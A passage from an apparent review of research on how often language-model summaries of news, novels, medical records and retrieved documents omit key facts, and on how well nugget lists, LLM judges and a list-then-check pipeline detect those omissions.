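The most direct measurement for news articles comes from Min and colleagues, whose 150 texts included 25 stories from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. The others were government reports, medical papers, hotel and travel bookings, meetings and interviews. Averaged over all six kinds of text, six large language models from 2024 covered between 37% (Gemma 2) and 55% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) of the key facts, and the older BART model covered 25%. The models generally covered more of the key facts in news than in meetings.

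Three crowd workers judged whether each summary contained each key fact, after seeing a language model's suggested answer. They agreed least about news, with a score of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement, so the results for news are somewhat less reliable than the rest. The news results also cover only 25 articles from two outlets.

The researchers translated all the texts into Chinese and repeated the test. Gemini 1.5 Pro lost about one point, but Llama 3.1 fell from 39% to 25%. Coverage also became less even. In the Chinese news summaries, models covered an article's main topic much more often than its counterarguments, so a reader could learn the right subject but only one side of it.

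A writer summarizing several articles has even more material to choose from. People miss things too, as they did when summarizing the Philippine Airlines articles, although the 100-word limit may have forced some of those omissions.

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU and BBC, 2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated more than 3,000 answers to news questions, in 14 languages, from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They judged whether each answer gave enough context, was accurate, was well sourced and separated opinion from fact. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025) reported that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious problems with sourcing and 20% had major problems with accuracy.

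The 45% combines all the criteria, so it is not an omission rate: a complete answer with a wrong attribution still counts. Missing context is also broader here than an omission from a summary. The assistants were answering questions about the news, not condensing a supplied article, so the journalists had no single source to check an answer against and had to know the story well enough to notice what was missing. An audit like this is closer to what readers experience than a test with 25 supplied articles, but it is harder to repeat and to score consistently.

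### Books

Books are so long that having people judge summaries of them is expensive. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) recruited 14 people who had already read recent novels for pleasure. Five models summarized 26 books published in 2023 or 2024, too new for the models to have learned much about them in training. Readers received $200 per book to assess its five summaries, which took about 11 hours on average.

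The books averaged about 121,000 tokens and the summaries about 600, a 200-fold reduction. Some of the models could not take in a whole book at once, so each model summarized the books in chunks and then merged the chunk summaries. The chunks held about 2,000 tokens for three of the models, 100,000 for GPT-4 Turbo and 180,000 for Claude 3 Opus.

The readers rated individual claims from each summary and commented on the claims as a whole. The researchers then recorded which comments reported an omission.

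| Model | Summaries with an omission noted | Claims rated faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 52.0% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4 | 65.4% | 78.2% |
| Mixtral | 65.4% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 80.8% | 77.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 84.6% | 71.5% |

Claude 3 Opus did best on both faithfulness and omissions, but the two measures were otherwise only loosely related. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, for example, were about equally faithful, but readers noted omissions in four more of GPT-4 Turbo's 26 summaries than in GPT-4's. That difference is small, so the order of the middle three models could easily change with another set of novels.

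Kim and colleagues sorted the omissions into five types: events, details, characters, relationships and themes. Missing events were the most common and affected 33% to 65% of the summaries, depending on the model. Missing details about a character, event or object affected 17% to 39%. GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral left out a crucial character in 23% of their summaries. Even a short event can matter a lot, because later events may make no sense without it.

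These percentages could be too low, because readers mentioned the omissions that struck them rather than working through a list. They could also be too high, because GPT-4 extracted the claims from the summaries, and if it missed one, the reader might have thought the summary had left it out. A more basic problem is that almost any reader can name something missing from a text cut to 1/200 of its length. The comments at least come from people who knew the whole book and had not seen a model's opinion of what mattered.

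The two models that read the books in the largest chunks tended to give too much space to the end of a book and too little to the beginning. Readers' comments pointed to this in at least 20% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries and 7.7% of GPT-4 Turbo's. Claude 3 Opus could read most of these novels in one piece, so the imbalance can't have come only from merging many small summaries. Summaries of other long documents, such as reports, could have the same problem and leave out assumptions or warnings given at the start.

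In *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025) later found a different weakness when they tested models on 16 novels, most of them published in 2025. They divided each book into passages of about 4,000 tokens and had GPT-4o extract each passage's themes, supporting ideas or events, and details. They then gave each model the entire book and a question about one passage, and checked how many of that passage's facts appeared in the answer. The questions were about either interpretation or plot. The table gives the range for the six models in the main test.

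| Kind of fact | Covered, interpretation questions | Covered, plot questions |
|---|---|---|
| Themes | 76–90% | 77–95% |
| Supporting ideas or events | 43–54% | 43–64% |
| Details | 11–27% | 15–38% |

The models usually included the main point and left out most of the details. Many of these omissions are appropriate in a summary, and a question about a character's motives may not require every detail in the passage. The detail scores are therefore a poor estimate of how often the models left out something that belonged in the answer. Longer answers did not contain noticeably more of the facts, which suggests that limited space does not fully explain the omissions.

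Coverage was also lowest for passages between 20% and 80% of the way through the book, and for details it was up to 10 percentage points lower there than at the beginning or end. A difference in tasks may explain why this seems to conflict with the earlier finding about neglected beginnings. A model summarizing a whole novel has to choose which parts to include and may favor the ending, whereas answering a question about one passage requires finding it, which appears to be hardest in the middle of a long text.

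Deng and colleagues also compared an open model, Qwen2.5-32B, with a version trained to reason. The reasoning version covered about seven percentage points fewer facts and made fewer false statements, the opposite of the conversation results. This comparison used only one pair of fairly small models, so it is weaker evidence than the conversation results, which were consistent across several pairs. Still, it suggests that the benefit of reasoning depends on the model and the task.

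### Medical records

Two papers published within about a month of each other reported very different omission rates for medical summaries. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reported 3.45%, while *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) reported 47%. The two rates do not contradict each other.

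The low figure is a rate per sentence, from a study in which Asgari and colleagues tested 18 ways of having language models write notes of medical consultations. Clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences, and the hallucination rate was 1.47%. The high figure is a rate per summary. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4 summarize doctors' notes from 100 visits to a San Francisco emergency department, and 47 of the summaries lacked at least one relevant piece of information.

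A low rate per sentence can produce a high rate per document. If each sentence has a probability *p* of being an omission, and the omissions are independent, the chance that a document of *n* sentences has at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.0345, the chance of at least one omission is 47% for 18 sentences and 83% for 50. The true figures would be somewhat lower because real omissions tend to cluster: a model that drops one test result may drop the next one too. But a hospital that read "3.45%" as the share of notes with an omission would badly underestimate how many need correction.

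The emergency department results show the same effect when the rate per summary is converted to a rate per part. The reviewers checked ten parts of each summary, such as the patient's history, the examination findings and the plan. If each of the 47 flawed summaries had an omission in only one part, the rate would be 47 out of 1,000 parts, or 4.7%. The real rate per part is probably higher, because some summaries may have had omissions in several parts, but it would still look much more reassuring than 47%.

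The studies also differ in what they count as important. In the emergency department study, two resident physicians read each summary and decided for themselves what was relevant. The summaries most often left out findings from the physical examination, such as a heart murmur or a cut, which were missing from 20 of GPT-4's summaries. Other summaries lacked scan results, treatment in the department or symptoms, and one did not mention a possible overdose of Tylenol. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* uses a stricter standard, based on what safe care requires. It reports examples but no rate, because the researchers considered the errors too difficult to label reliably.

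The omission rate can be much lower if only serious omissions count. In the emergency department study, a senior physician scored each of GPT-4's errors for the harm it might cause, from 0 for none to 7 for death. Omissions averaged 0.67 and hallucinations 0.42. Only two omissions, in separate summaries, could have caused permanent harm. One summary did not say that staff had activated the emergency procedure for a stroke, and the other left out a measurement of the pressure inside the patient's eye. Counting only these two would lower the rate from 47% to 2%. That figure is a rough guide at best, because it depends on one physician's opinion of what might have happened.

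According to the software vendor Respan, 16.7% of the omissions behind the lower figure, 3.45%, were major, compared with 44% of the hallucinations. That would mean fewer than 0.6% of sentences involved a major omission. Asgari and colleagues include employees of Tortus AI, a company that makes software for clinical notes, so they had an interest in low rates. The figures could still be right, but this is a reason to want someone else to repeat the measurement.

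Shorter summaries did not necessarily omit more. GPT-4's emergency summaries had a median of 235 words, while those by the older GPT-3.5 Turbo had about 370, but 47% of GPT-4's summaries had an omission, compared with 50% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. GPT-4's summaries also had fewer false statements. Both models are from 2023, and newer ones would probably do better, as they did with the medical consultations that Zhou and colleagues tested.

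Rates for hallucination vary just as widely. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for researchers who study medical summaries, cites published rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. It also cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analyzed the risk to patients. Without such an analysis, a reader can't tell whether a rate of 47% refers to dangerous summaries or to ones that lack a minor examination finding.

Some studies ask doctors to rate completeness from 1 to 5 instead of counting omissions. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, notes written by a model for the next medical team averaged 4.00, and notes written by physicians averaged 4.16. However, 8% of the ratings for the model's notes were 2 out of 5, compared with 2% for the physicians' notes. An average can hide a small group of poor summaries, which are the ones a reviewer most needs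 to find. Fewer than half of the ratings for the physicians' notes were a 5, so those notes were not always complete either.

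## Summaries written to answer a question

A manager who asks "Can we rely on this system?" needs four facts from the backup report: that the nightly backups were completed, how the trial restores went, that billing records were lost, and that the fix has no date. The backup summary covers only the nightly backups, so its completeness is 1/4. If the manager instead asks "What does it cost and do staff like it?", the key facts are the price and the ease of use. The same summary includes both, so its completeness is 2/2.

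A query-focused summary is written to answer a stated question. QMSum, the collection of meetings that Karkehabadi and colleagues used in their tests, contains such summaries. The definition of an omission stays the same, but the question determines many of the importance labels. Two people could still agree that the manager is asking about reliability and disagree about whether the answer has to mention the undated fix.

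### The nugget method

In 2003, the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations in which many teams test their systems on the same questions, introduced a way of scoring such answers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs TREC and employs the assessors who do the scoring. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) explains that an assessor reads the relevant documents and lists short facts, called nuggets. The assessor marks each nugget "vital" if a good answer must include it, or "okay" if it is useful but not essential, and then checks each answer for every nugget, in any wording.

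The main score in recent evaluations is

vital score = Σ *p*ᵢ / *N*,

where the sum runs over the *N* vital nuggets, and *p*ᵢ is 1 if the answer fully supports nugget *i* and 0 otherwise. Another score applies the same formula to all the nuggets.

Suppose an assessor marks the restore results and the lost billing records as vital for the question about reliability, and the other two facts as okay. The backup summary then has a vital score of 0/2 and an overall score of 1/4. Adding "trial restores worked" would change neither score, because partial support doesn't count towards them.

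### Automating the list and the matching

Since 2024, TREC has used nuggets to evaluate retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents and writes an answer with citations. A fact may be missing from the answer because the system never retrieved it, or because the system retrieved it but left it out. The score is the same in both cases.

Assessors took about two and a half hours per question to write a list of nuggets, and about one hour to edit a list drafted by a model. Pradeep and colleagues automated the whole process with GPT-4o. The model reads the relevant passages, builds a list of at most 30 nuggets, labels each one vital or okay, and keeps the top 20. It then checks the answers against the list.

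The researchers tested whether this ranked systems in the same order as people did. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.8 means the rankings agree on nine pairs out of ten.

For 45 sets of answers, the automatic vital scores had a tau of 0.887 with scores from assessors who had edited a model's draft, and 0.727 with scores from assessors who had written their own lists. Part of the difference arose because the first comparison used 36 questions and the second used 20. With only 20 questions, the first tau fell to 0.826. The rest may be due to the drafts, since an assessor who starts from a model's list is likely to finish with a similar one.

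Agreement on individual questions was much lower, with average taus between 0.360 and 0.539, so the rankings disagreed on roughly a quarter to a third of the pairs. Pradeep and colleagues conclude that their method can compare systems but is inadequate for diagnosing individual answers, which is what a reviewer looking for omissions needs to do. When people edited the list and the model did only the matching, the average tau for the vital score rose from 0.490 to 0.662.

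Models can also be stricter or more lenient than people. Given the same edited nuggets in 2024, assessors found full support in 35.6% of cases and GPT-4o in 27.2%, mainly because GPT-4o more often chose "partial support". In 2025, when the questions were longer and GPT-4.1 did the matching, the model was more lenient than people. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 20 systems scored by people got higher vital scores from GPT-4.1. The best of them covered 39% of the vital nuggets according to people and 48% according to GPT-4.1.

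The same system covered 70% of the subtopics in the questions, again as judged by people. A subtopic counts as covered if the answer fully supports at least one of its nuggets, so an answer can cover most subtopics while omitting most of the vital facts.

### Which facts go on the list

In *DoGMaTiQ*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) write each nugget as a question with a set of acceptable answers. "How tall is the Statue of Liberty?" can have the answers "305 feet" and "93 meters", which might be counted as two facts in a list of statements. They tested their lists on two TREC collections of news reports. When a model both wrote the lists and did the matching, the resulting rankings had taus of 0.505 and 0.586 with fully human scoring. Replacing the model's lists with human ones raised these only to 0.578 and 0.630, so most of the disagreement came from the matching.

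The pipeline produces far more than 20 nuggets and has to choose 20. Keeping the facts that appeared most often across the documents, much as the Pyramid method counts how many human summaries contain a fact, gave a tau of 0.541 with rankings from human lists. Choosing 20 at random did better (0.591), and a classifier trained on 19 qualities, such as relevance and clarity, reached 0.734. Frequency probably works better in the Pyramid method because each writer has already decided what belongs in a summary, whereas a fact can appear in many documents simply because it is common background.

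When Llama rather than Claude wrote the nuggets, the classifier's tau fell to 0.319. Ten of the systems under test also used Llama to write nuggets for their own reports, and their scores were inflated. A model from the same family as the writer can overlook the same facts, so its nuggets are a poor check for omissions in that writer's reports.

Citation rules can lower a score too. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) describes an evaluation in which a nugget counts only if the answer supports it with a citation. A low score may therefore mean that the answer contains the facts but doesn't cite them properly.

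The 2026 results show how much depends on who writes the list. Systems produced reports of up to 1,024 words, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol matched them against three sets of expected facts. Zendel, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026*, give the official vital scores:

| Questions | Who wrote the list | Median system | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First batch (17) | People, from their own sense of a good answer | 0.716 | 0.892 |
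| Second batch (25) | People, from the documents | 0.488 | 0.729 |
| Second batch (the same 25) | A model, from the documents | 0.155 | 0.666 |

On the second batch, the median system covered about half of the facts that people considered vital and less than a sixth of the facts that a model considered vital. Longer reports tended to score higher, especially against the model's list, so part of the gap may reflect how much detail that list required. Readers therefore need to know where the list came from to interpret a completeness score.

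People did not always prefer the more complete report. On 13 of the first 17 questions, they favored a system built on the open model GLM-5 over one built on GPT-5.6 Sol, although the GLM-5 system covered slightly fewer vital facts (85% against 89%). On a question about school safety, the GLM-5 report won 13 of its 14 comparisons despite covering only 25% of the vital facts, while the GPT-5.6 report covered 75% and won six of 14. GLM-5's reports were easier to read, but the researchers could not show that this was why people preferred them.

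For the second batch, assessors listed facts from the documents before comparing reports, and they leaned toward the more complete system. Making the list may have helped them notice omissions, but the questions had also changed, and the difference could be due to chance.

One of the GLM-5 reports failed in a way that a check for false statements would probably have missed. The system had drafted 922 words on the rules for using AI in hiring. When a review step prompted it to add a citation to the opening sentence, it returned only that sentence. The software accepted those 21 words as the final report, which received a coverage score of 0.

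### Planted facts

Researchers can avoid arguing about which facts belong in an answer by generating the documents to be summarized. For *Summary of a Haystack*, Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) had language models write ten collections of about 100 documents each, either conversations or news articles, with each fact planted in at least five documents. Each question covered one subtopic, such as how students manage stress before an exam. Because the researchers had planted the facts, they knew which ones belonged in the answer and which documents contained them.

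A summary gets 100 points for covering a fact fully, 50 for covering it partly and 0 for leaving it out. Each covered fact also gets a citation score, the F1 between the documents cited and those that contain the fact. The joint score multiplies the two and averages over all the expected facts. In one of the researchers' examples, a summary covers one fact fully, one partly and one not at all, so its coverage is 50. With citation scores of 29 and 73 for the covered facts, the joint score is

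(100 × 0.29 + 50 × 0.73 + 0) / 3 ≈ 22.

Two people wrote ten summaries using only the relevant documents, and averaged 74.5 for coverage and 56.1 for the joint score. Also given only the relevant documents, Claude 3 Opus scored 81.4 for coverage, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had the best joint score of any model, at 44.6. Three of the ten models tested covered more of the facts than the people did, but all ten were worse at citing sources. When Claude 3 Opus had to read a whole collection, its coverage fell only to 76.2, but its joint score fell to 18.0.

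The coverage scores are probably higher than they would be in practice. The instructions specified how many bullet points to write, and this matched the number of expected facts, so the models could stop once they had found that many. A real reader seldom knows that number. Each fact also appeared in five or more documents, which made it harder to miss, whereas the lost billing records might appear in a single line of one technician's log.

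*DRBench* (2025), a benchmark from the software company ServiceNow and several Canadian universities, is closer to that situation. It has 100 research questions about invented companies and 1,093 expected facts. Some come from public web pages, and the rest are hidden in files such as emails, chats and spreadsheets. The files also contain distractors, plausible facts that don't help answer the question and that a good report should leave out. The researchers found that AI agents could find and summarize documents but often missed the most valuable facts.

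A system can run a similar check on its own summaries. *ReadingMachine* (2026) describes a pipeline that extracts facts from many documents, sorts them by theme and summarizes each theme. A language model then compares each summary with the facts assigned to it, and another step rewrites the summary to include any that are missing. The check is designed to favor false alarms over missed omissions. That may be a poor choice, since Zou and colleagues found that wrongly marked omissions hurt revised summaries more than missed ones did. The check also can't restore facts that the pipeline never extracted.

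### Statement graphs and direct questions

Dejl and colleagues compared three methods that take the expected facts from a set of background texts, so the methods need neither planted facts nor a list made by people.

Their entailment method discards single statements from the texts that have little to do with the question, then arranges the rest in a graph with the single statements from the answer. A language model draws an arrow from one statement to another if the first entails the second, and statements that entail each other merge into one. A statement from the texts counts as covered if arrows lead to it from any statement in the answer, directly or through other statements.

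The graph lets a reviewer see why the method counted a fact as covered or missing, but one wrong arrow can affect several facts. For example, if the model wrongly decides that "all nightly backups ran" entails "the company can recover its files", every statement that follows from the second claim would also count as covered.

In the direct method, a model receives the question, the texts and the answer together and must identify which facts the answer covers and which it omits. In the hand check, this method was fully correct on 88% of answers, the question-and-answer method on 66%, and the graph method on 48%.

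The contradictory texts in the automatic tests also show whether a method detects a one-sided answer. Suppose one technician logs that the billing restore failed and another logs that it succeeded. An answer that reports only the success agrees with one log but leaves out the conflict. The best version of the direct method, using Meta's Llama 4, gave scores consistent with what the researchers knew about each answer 85% of the time, compared with 81% for the best question-and-answer version.

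The direct method is a sensible first choice because it is also the cheapest. Its results depend heavily on the model, though, so anyone switching models should test it again.

None of the three methods accounts for whether a source is reliable. If one technician's log is wrong, an answer that leaves it out still loses points. It is useful to find conflicting evidence that an answer omitted, but a person has to decide whether the answer should mention both sides.

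### Questions the source does not answer

Suppose the manager asks how long it takes to restore a full server. None of the eight facts in the report helps answer this, so the list of key facts is empty and completeness is 0/0. The summary should state that the report doesn't include this information, but it gets no credit for doing so if the score counts only facts from the source.

Something similar affected the 2026 TREC scores. For two of the 25 questions in the second batch, the assessors' lists had no vital nuggets. Every system scored zero on these, so a perfect system could reach only 23/25, or 0.92. The questions may have been answerable, but an empty list affects the score in the same way as an unanswerable question.

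A list written from the question alone has the opposite problem, because it can include an item, such as a restore time, that no document contains. Dejl and colleagues' question-and-answer method avoids this by answering its questions from the background texts. If the texts don't contain an answer, the summary can't have omitted it. This treatment is fair, but the results also don't show that the manager's question went unanswered.

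A better solution is to include the gap in the list of key facts, such as "The report does not give restore times," so that a checker can look for it like any other fact. This is worth checking because models in Madiraju's experiments pointed out a missing price less often when the question supplied a number they could use instead.

Sometimes the source answers only part of a question. If the manager asks whether the fix will arrive by June, the relevant fact is that the vendor promises a fix but gives no date. Shortening this to "The vendor promises a fix" would leave out that there is no date, which is the part that addresses the manager's question.

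### Dangers the asker did not ask about

The backup summary gets full marks for the question about cost and staff opinion, even though it omits that the system failed one restore in five. The failure rate isn't part of the answer to that question, but it matters to the manager, who may buy the system after reading the summary.

Most of the methods above would probably filter out the failed restore. Dejl and colleagues discard facts that have little relevance to the question, and Pradeep and colleagues ask the model for the information that the question requires. In DRBench, the failed restore could even count as a distractor for a question about price, so a system would score higher by leaving it out. These filters keep the lists short, but they all depend on the person having asked the right question.

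Recording the asker's purpose along with the question helps to identify which omissions matter. DRBench assigns a company and a job role to every question, and Li and colleagues' 19 qualities include how well a nugget fits the asker's goal, background and role. If the request includes the fact that the manager is deciding whether to buy, the failed restore is relevant even when the question is about price. An accountant who needs the same price for a budget would not need to know about the restore.

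Another safeguard is a separate list of dangers, chosen the way MED-OMIT chooses critical facts, by asking what could go wrong if the reader didn't know them. This list needs its own score because, on a combined list of 20 key facts and one serious danger from the source, an answer that left out only the danger would score 20/21, or 95%.

A danger list also needs a limit, because an answer that includes every possible warning is hard to use. If a nurse asks for the dose of an antibiotic and the record shows an allergic reaction to it the day before, almost everyone would want the answer to mention the reaction. It is harder to decide whether an answer should mention a mild rash from a different drug ten years ago.

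The person asking can't write this list because they didn't know about the danger. A model that sees only the question can write part of it. In one of Zendel and colleagues' systems, a model read the request and listed up to eight things a good answer should contain, before another stage searched for evidence. Given the manager's question about price, such a model might list whether restores work, which a buyer also needs to know, but it couldn't list the billing records. This system had a vital score of 0.892 on the first batch of questions, compared with 0.790 for a simpler version, but the two were almost equal on the second batch when people wrote the nuggets (0.684 and 0.679). Neither difference was statistically significant, and the systems also differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that planning from the question reduces omissions.

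## Asking a model what is missing, and listing the facts first

The easiest way to look for omissions is to give a language model the source and the summary and ask whether anything important is missing. Fox and colleagues compared this with list-then-check, in which a model lists the facts in the source and then looks for each one in the summary. They used notes of medical consultations. Doctors increasingly get these notes from AI scribes, which are programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note.

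The researchers work for Composo, a company that builds evaluation tools, and they recommend a list-then-check pipeline that they designed themselves. They published the benchmark, the prompts and nearly all of the judges' answers, so others can check most of the results.

### Notes with one known flaw

To test a judge, researchers need notes in which they know what is missing. Public collections pair consultations with notes by clinicians, but those notes can't be assumed complete. Fox and colleagues had a language model compare 98 of them with the transcripts, and it found at least one important discrepancy in every note. The British notes, from consultations between doctors and actors, averaged 10.7 important discrepancies each, and the American ones 7.1. Missing facts were the most common kind. Another kind was overstated certainty, as when a doctor said "i think you've got a little contusion"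 and the note recorded a definite diagnosis.

The model applied strict criteria, and the British notes are brief by design, so these figures probably overstate the notes' faults. Even so, using the notes as the standard would hide any omission that the clinician had also made.

The researchers therefore started from the transcripts:

1. A model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing any note, and three more model calls check the list.
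2. A model corrects the clinician's note against the transcript and the list. The result is the intact note.
3. For each pair, a program or a model removes, adds or alters one fact in a copy of the intact note.
4. Further model checks test whether anything else has changed, and the researchers discard pairs that fail.

For 27 consultations that the researchers had written, the model's lists included 646 of the 650 facts on the human authors' lists. The model's lists were also much longer, averaging about 42 facts compared with 24. The researchers then had a model pick out the core facts, which reduced the average to between 25 and 33, depending on the group of consultations. Even after correction, 17 of the 98 clinicians' notes failed the strictest check.

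Removing a fact from a medical note was difficult because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, 55 failed, most often because a mention remained or the note no longer read naturally.

The finished benchmark has 500 pairs. The evaluation used 495 of them, 293 with an omission and 202 with added or altered content. The 202 came from an earlier version of the benchmark, so comparing the two kinds of error also means comparing two methods of construction. The gap between the two kinds widened slightly when the researchers used only the newly built omissions, which is some reassurance that the difference in construction doesn't explain it.

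### A rubric for severity

Two models that graded the severity of the same 171 possible errors without guidance barely agreed, with a kappa of 0.18. Fox and colleagues then wrote a rubric with three grades:

- Critical: the error could plausibly change what a clinician does or create a safety risk. A missing drug allergy is critical.
- Supporting: the error weakens the record but probably wouldn't change what happens next. An example is leaving out the patient's occupation when no immediate decision depends on it.
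- Peripheral: the error has no plausible clinical consequence, as when a note leaves out small talk.

A grader asks, in order, whether the error might change what the next clinician does, whether it removes a safeguard, and whether it makes the record materially worse. A grader who can't decide between two grades chooses the lower one. In the backup example, the failed restore would be critical because it could change the decision to buy, and the Tuesday meetings would be peripheral.

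Agreement rose to a kappa of 0.66 with the rubric, but the graders and the items had also changed. The first comparison used two generations of one company's model, and the second used models from two companies on 683 items. Applying the rubric in the original, harder kind of comparison gave a kappa between 0.50 and 0.56, so the rubric probably accounts for most of the improvement.

Agreement doesn't show that the grades are right. The rubric also made one model grade more severely, raising the share of errors it rated critical from 51% to 64%. A clinician with no other role in the research graded 12 errors from a companion study, matching the existing grade on nine and differing by one grade on the other three. This is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

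### Eight ways to ask

The researchers built eight judges by combining three two-way choices. Some judges checked only whether the transcript supported the note, while others also checked whether the note left out anything important. Each judge gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10. It judged each note once, or eight times with the results averaged. All eight judges used OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had to answer without reasoning first.

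| Judge | Paired score, added or altered content | Paired score, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Intact notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes/no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support only, yes/no, eight times | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support only, score, once | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support only, score, eight times | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
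| Support and completeness, yes/no, once | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness, yes/no, eight times | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness, score, once | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness, score, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The paired score, which measures how often a judge rates the flawed note below the intact one, was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Four of the judges were not told to look for omissions, so their poor results are unsurprising. The other four, which were told to, did only slightly better, at 0.54 to 0.63.

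Even these scores make the judges look more useful than they would be on single notes. Suppose a judge gives one patient's intact note a 9 and the flawed version an 8, and gives another patient's notes a 7 and a 6. The paired score is perfect, but any threshold that flags the flawed note with an 8 also flags the intact note with a 7. The best of the eight judges had a paired score of 0.634 but an AUROC of 0.575. It flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the intact ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

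The same judge did much better on a separate collection of medical texts in which physicians had labeled wrong statements, catching 51% of the flawed texts with a false-alarm rate of 10%. That collection contains no omissions, so it cannot test how well the judge detects them. In a study by Biro and colleagues, physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, which suggests that omissions are not inevitably harder to catch.

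### Flagging more without detecting more

Fox and colleagues tried five remedies, three of which are the choices in the table. The first was to ask about completeness. For the judge that gave a single yes-or-no answer, this raised the share of flawed notes it flagged from 9.6% to 40.3% and the share of intact notes it flagged from 8.9% to 31.8%. Most of the improvement came from flagging more notes of both kinds, and the remaining difference was not statistically reliable.

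The second remedy, asking for a score, had the opposite effect. When the judge that also checked completeness gave one score instead of a yes or no, it flagged only 4.7% of the flawed notes and 5.7% of the intact ones. The third, asking eight times, raised these figures to 8.3% and 6.5%.

The fourth was to reword the instructions. A judge that Composo uses in its own products is instructed that omissions "are NOT errors". Deleting this lowered detection from 16.4% to 13.1%. Adding an instruction to report clinically significant omissions then raised it to 25.6%. All three versions flagged 12.1% of the intact notes, so the added instruction improved detection without raising the false-alarm rate. The researchers still count this as a failure, because they require a false-alarm rate of 10% or less, and the judge also missed about three quarters of the flawed notes.

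The fifth remedy was GEPA, a method in which a model reads a judge's mistakes and rewrites the judge's prompt, and a program keeps the versions that score better. For a judge that scored whole notes, the best new prompt improved the paired score by 7.3 points on the 20 consultations used to choose it. On 47 new consultations the gain was 0.4 points, and the judge flagged 11 of 131 flawed notes, down from 17. A prompt for checking individual facts gained 5.2 points on the first set but lost 2.3 on the second. The first set was too small to show whether a prompt was better or had scored well by chance.

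### The pipeline, step by step

The list-then-check pipeline repeats much of the work that went into building the benchmark:

1. Extract. Claude Opus 5 reads the transcript, but not the note, and lists the clinically important facts with supporting evidence. The average list has 39 facts.
2. Audit. GPT-5.5 removes facts that are duplicates, lack support or don't belong in a note, and grades the rest using the severity rubric. About 38 remain.
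3. Check. GPT-5.4 reads the note and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent. It doesn't see the severity grades, which might influence how hard it looks.
4. Look again. GPT-5.5 searches the note for each fact marked absent and has to quote the words that express it.
5. Decide. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is still absent.

The pipeline flagged 72 of the 293 notes with an omission (24.6%) and three of the 112 intact notes (2.7%). It flagged 39.7% of the notes that were missing a critical fact. The second search in step 4 found 79 of 299 facts that the first had missed, but it had no measurable effect on how well the pipeline separated flawed notes from intact ones.

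On the 47 consultations set aside for testing, the rule in step 5 detected 20.6% of the flawed notes. Flagging notes whose average coverage score fell below a threshold detected only 7.6%, using the same verdicts and with the same 2.1% false-alarm rate. The average did worse because one missing fact out of 38 hardly changes it. Intact notes scored 95.3% and notes with an omission scored 92.9%. The researchers thought of the rule after seeing the test verdicts, which would usually be a reason for suspicion, but it also detected 27.8% of the omissions in the other consultations.

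The rule depends on the severity grades. Extending it to supporting facts raised detection to 59.0% but also flagged 35.7% of the intact notes, because good notes often omit such facts. A physician among the authors reviewed ten facts that had triggered flags and, without seeing the model's grades, called only one critical. After reading the model's reasons, the physician called six critical and four supporting. The flagged facts therefore mattered, although the model sometimes graded them too severely.

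To find out why the pipeline worked, the researchers gave the ordinary judge the audited list of facts but still asked for one overall score. Its paired score on omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.634. A simpler pipeline with only the extraction and checking steps, which gave a separate verdict on each fact, scored 0.786. The list therefore accounts for about a third of the gain, and checking each fact separately accounts for the rest. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that models are better at judging candidates one at a time than at producing a complete list.

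The method can miss false statements, because adding one to a note doesn't remove any of the expected facts, so coverage stays the same. The full pipeline's paired score for added or altered content was 0.661, lower than that of any of the eight ordinary judges. Anyone using the method needs a separate check for false statements.

### One prompt with room to reason

GEPA's first search produced a prompt that tells the model to "build a mental inventory" of the important facts and then check the note for each one. In the original test, the model using this prompt flagged 23.0% of the notes with an omission and 21.9% of the intact ones. But it had to answer without reasoning, so it could not list the facts first.

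The researchers reran the same prompt with high reasoning effort and a limit of 12,000 tokens. This time the model gave more than 90% of the intact notes 10 out of 10, which suggested running the prompt three times and flagging a note if at least two scores are below 10.

| | Pipeline | Single prompt with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
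| Intact notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Paired score, added or altered content | 0.661 | 0.978 |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 per run |

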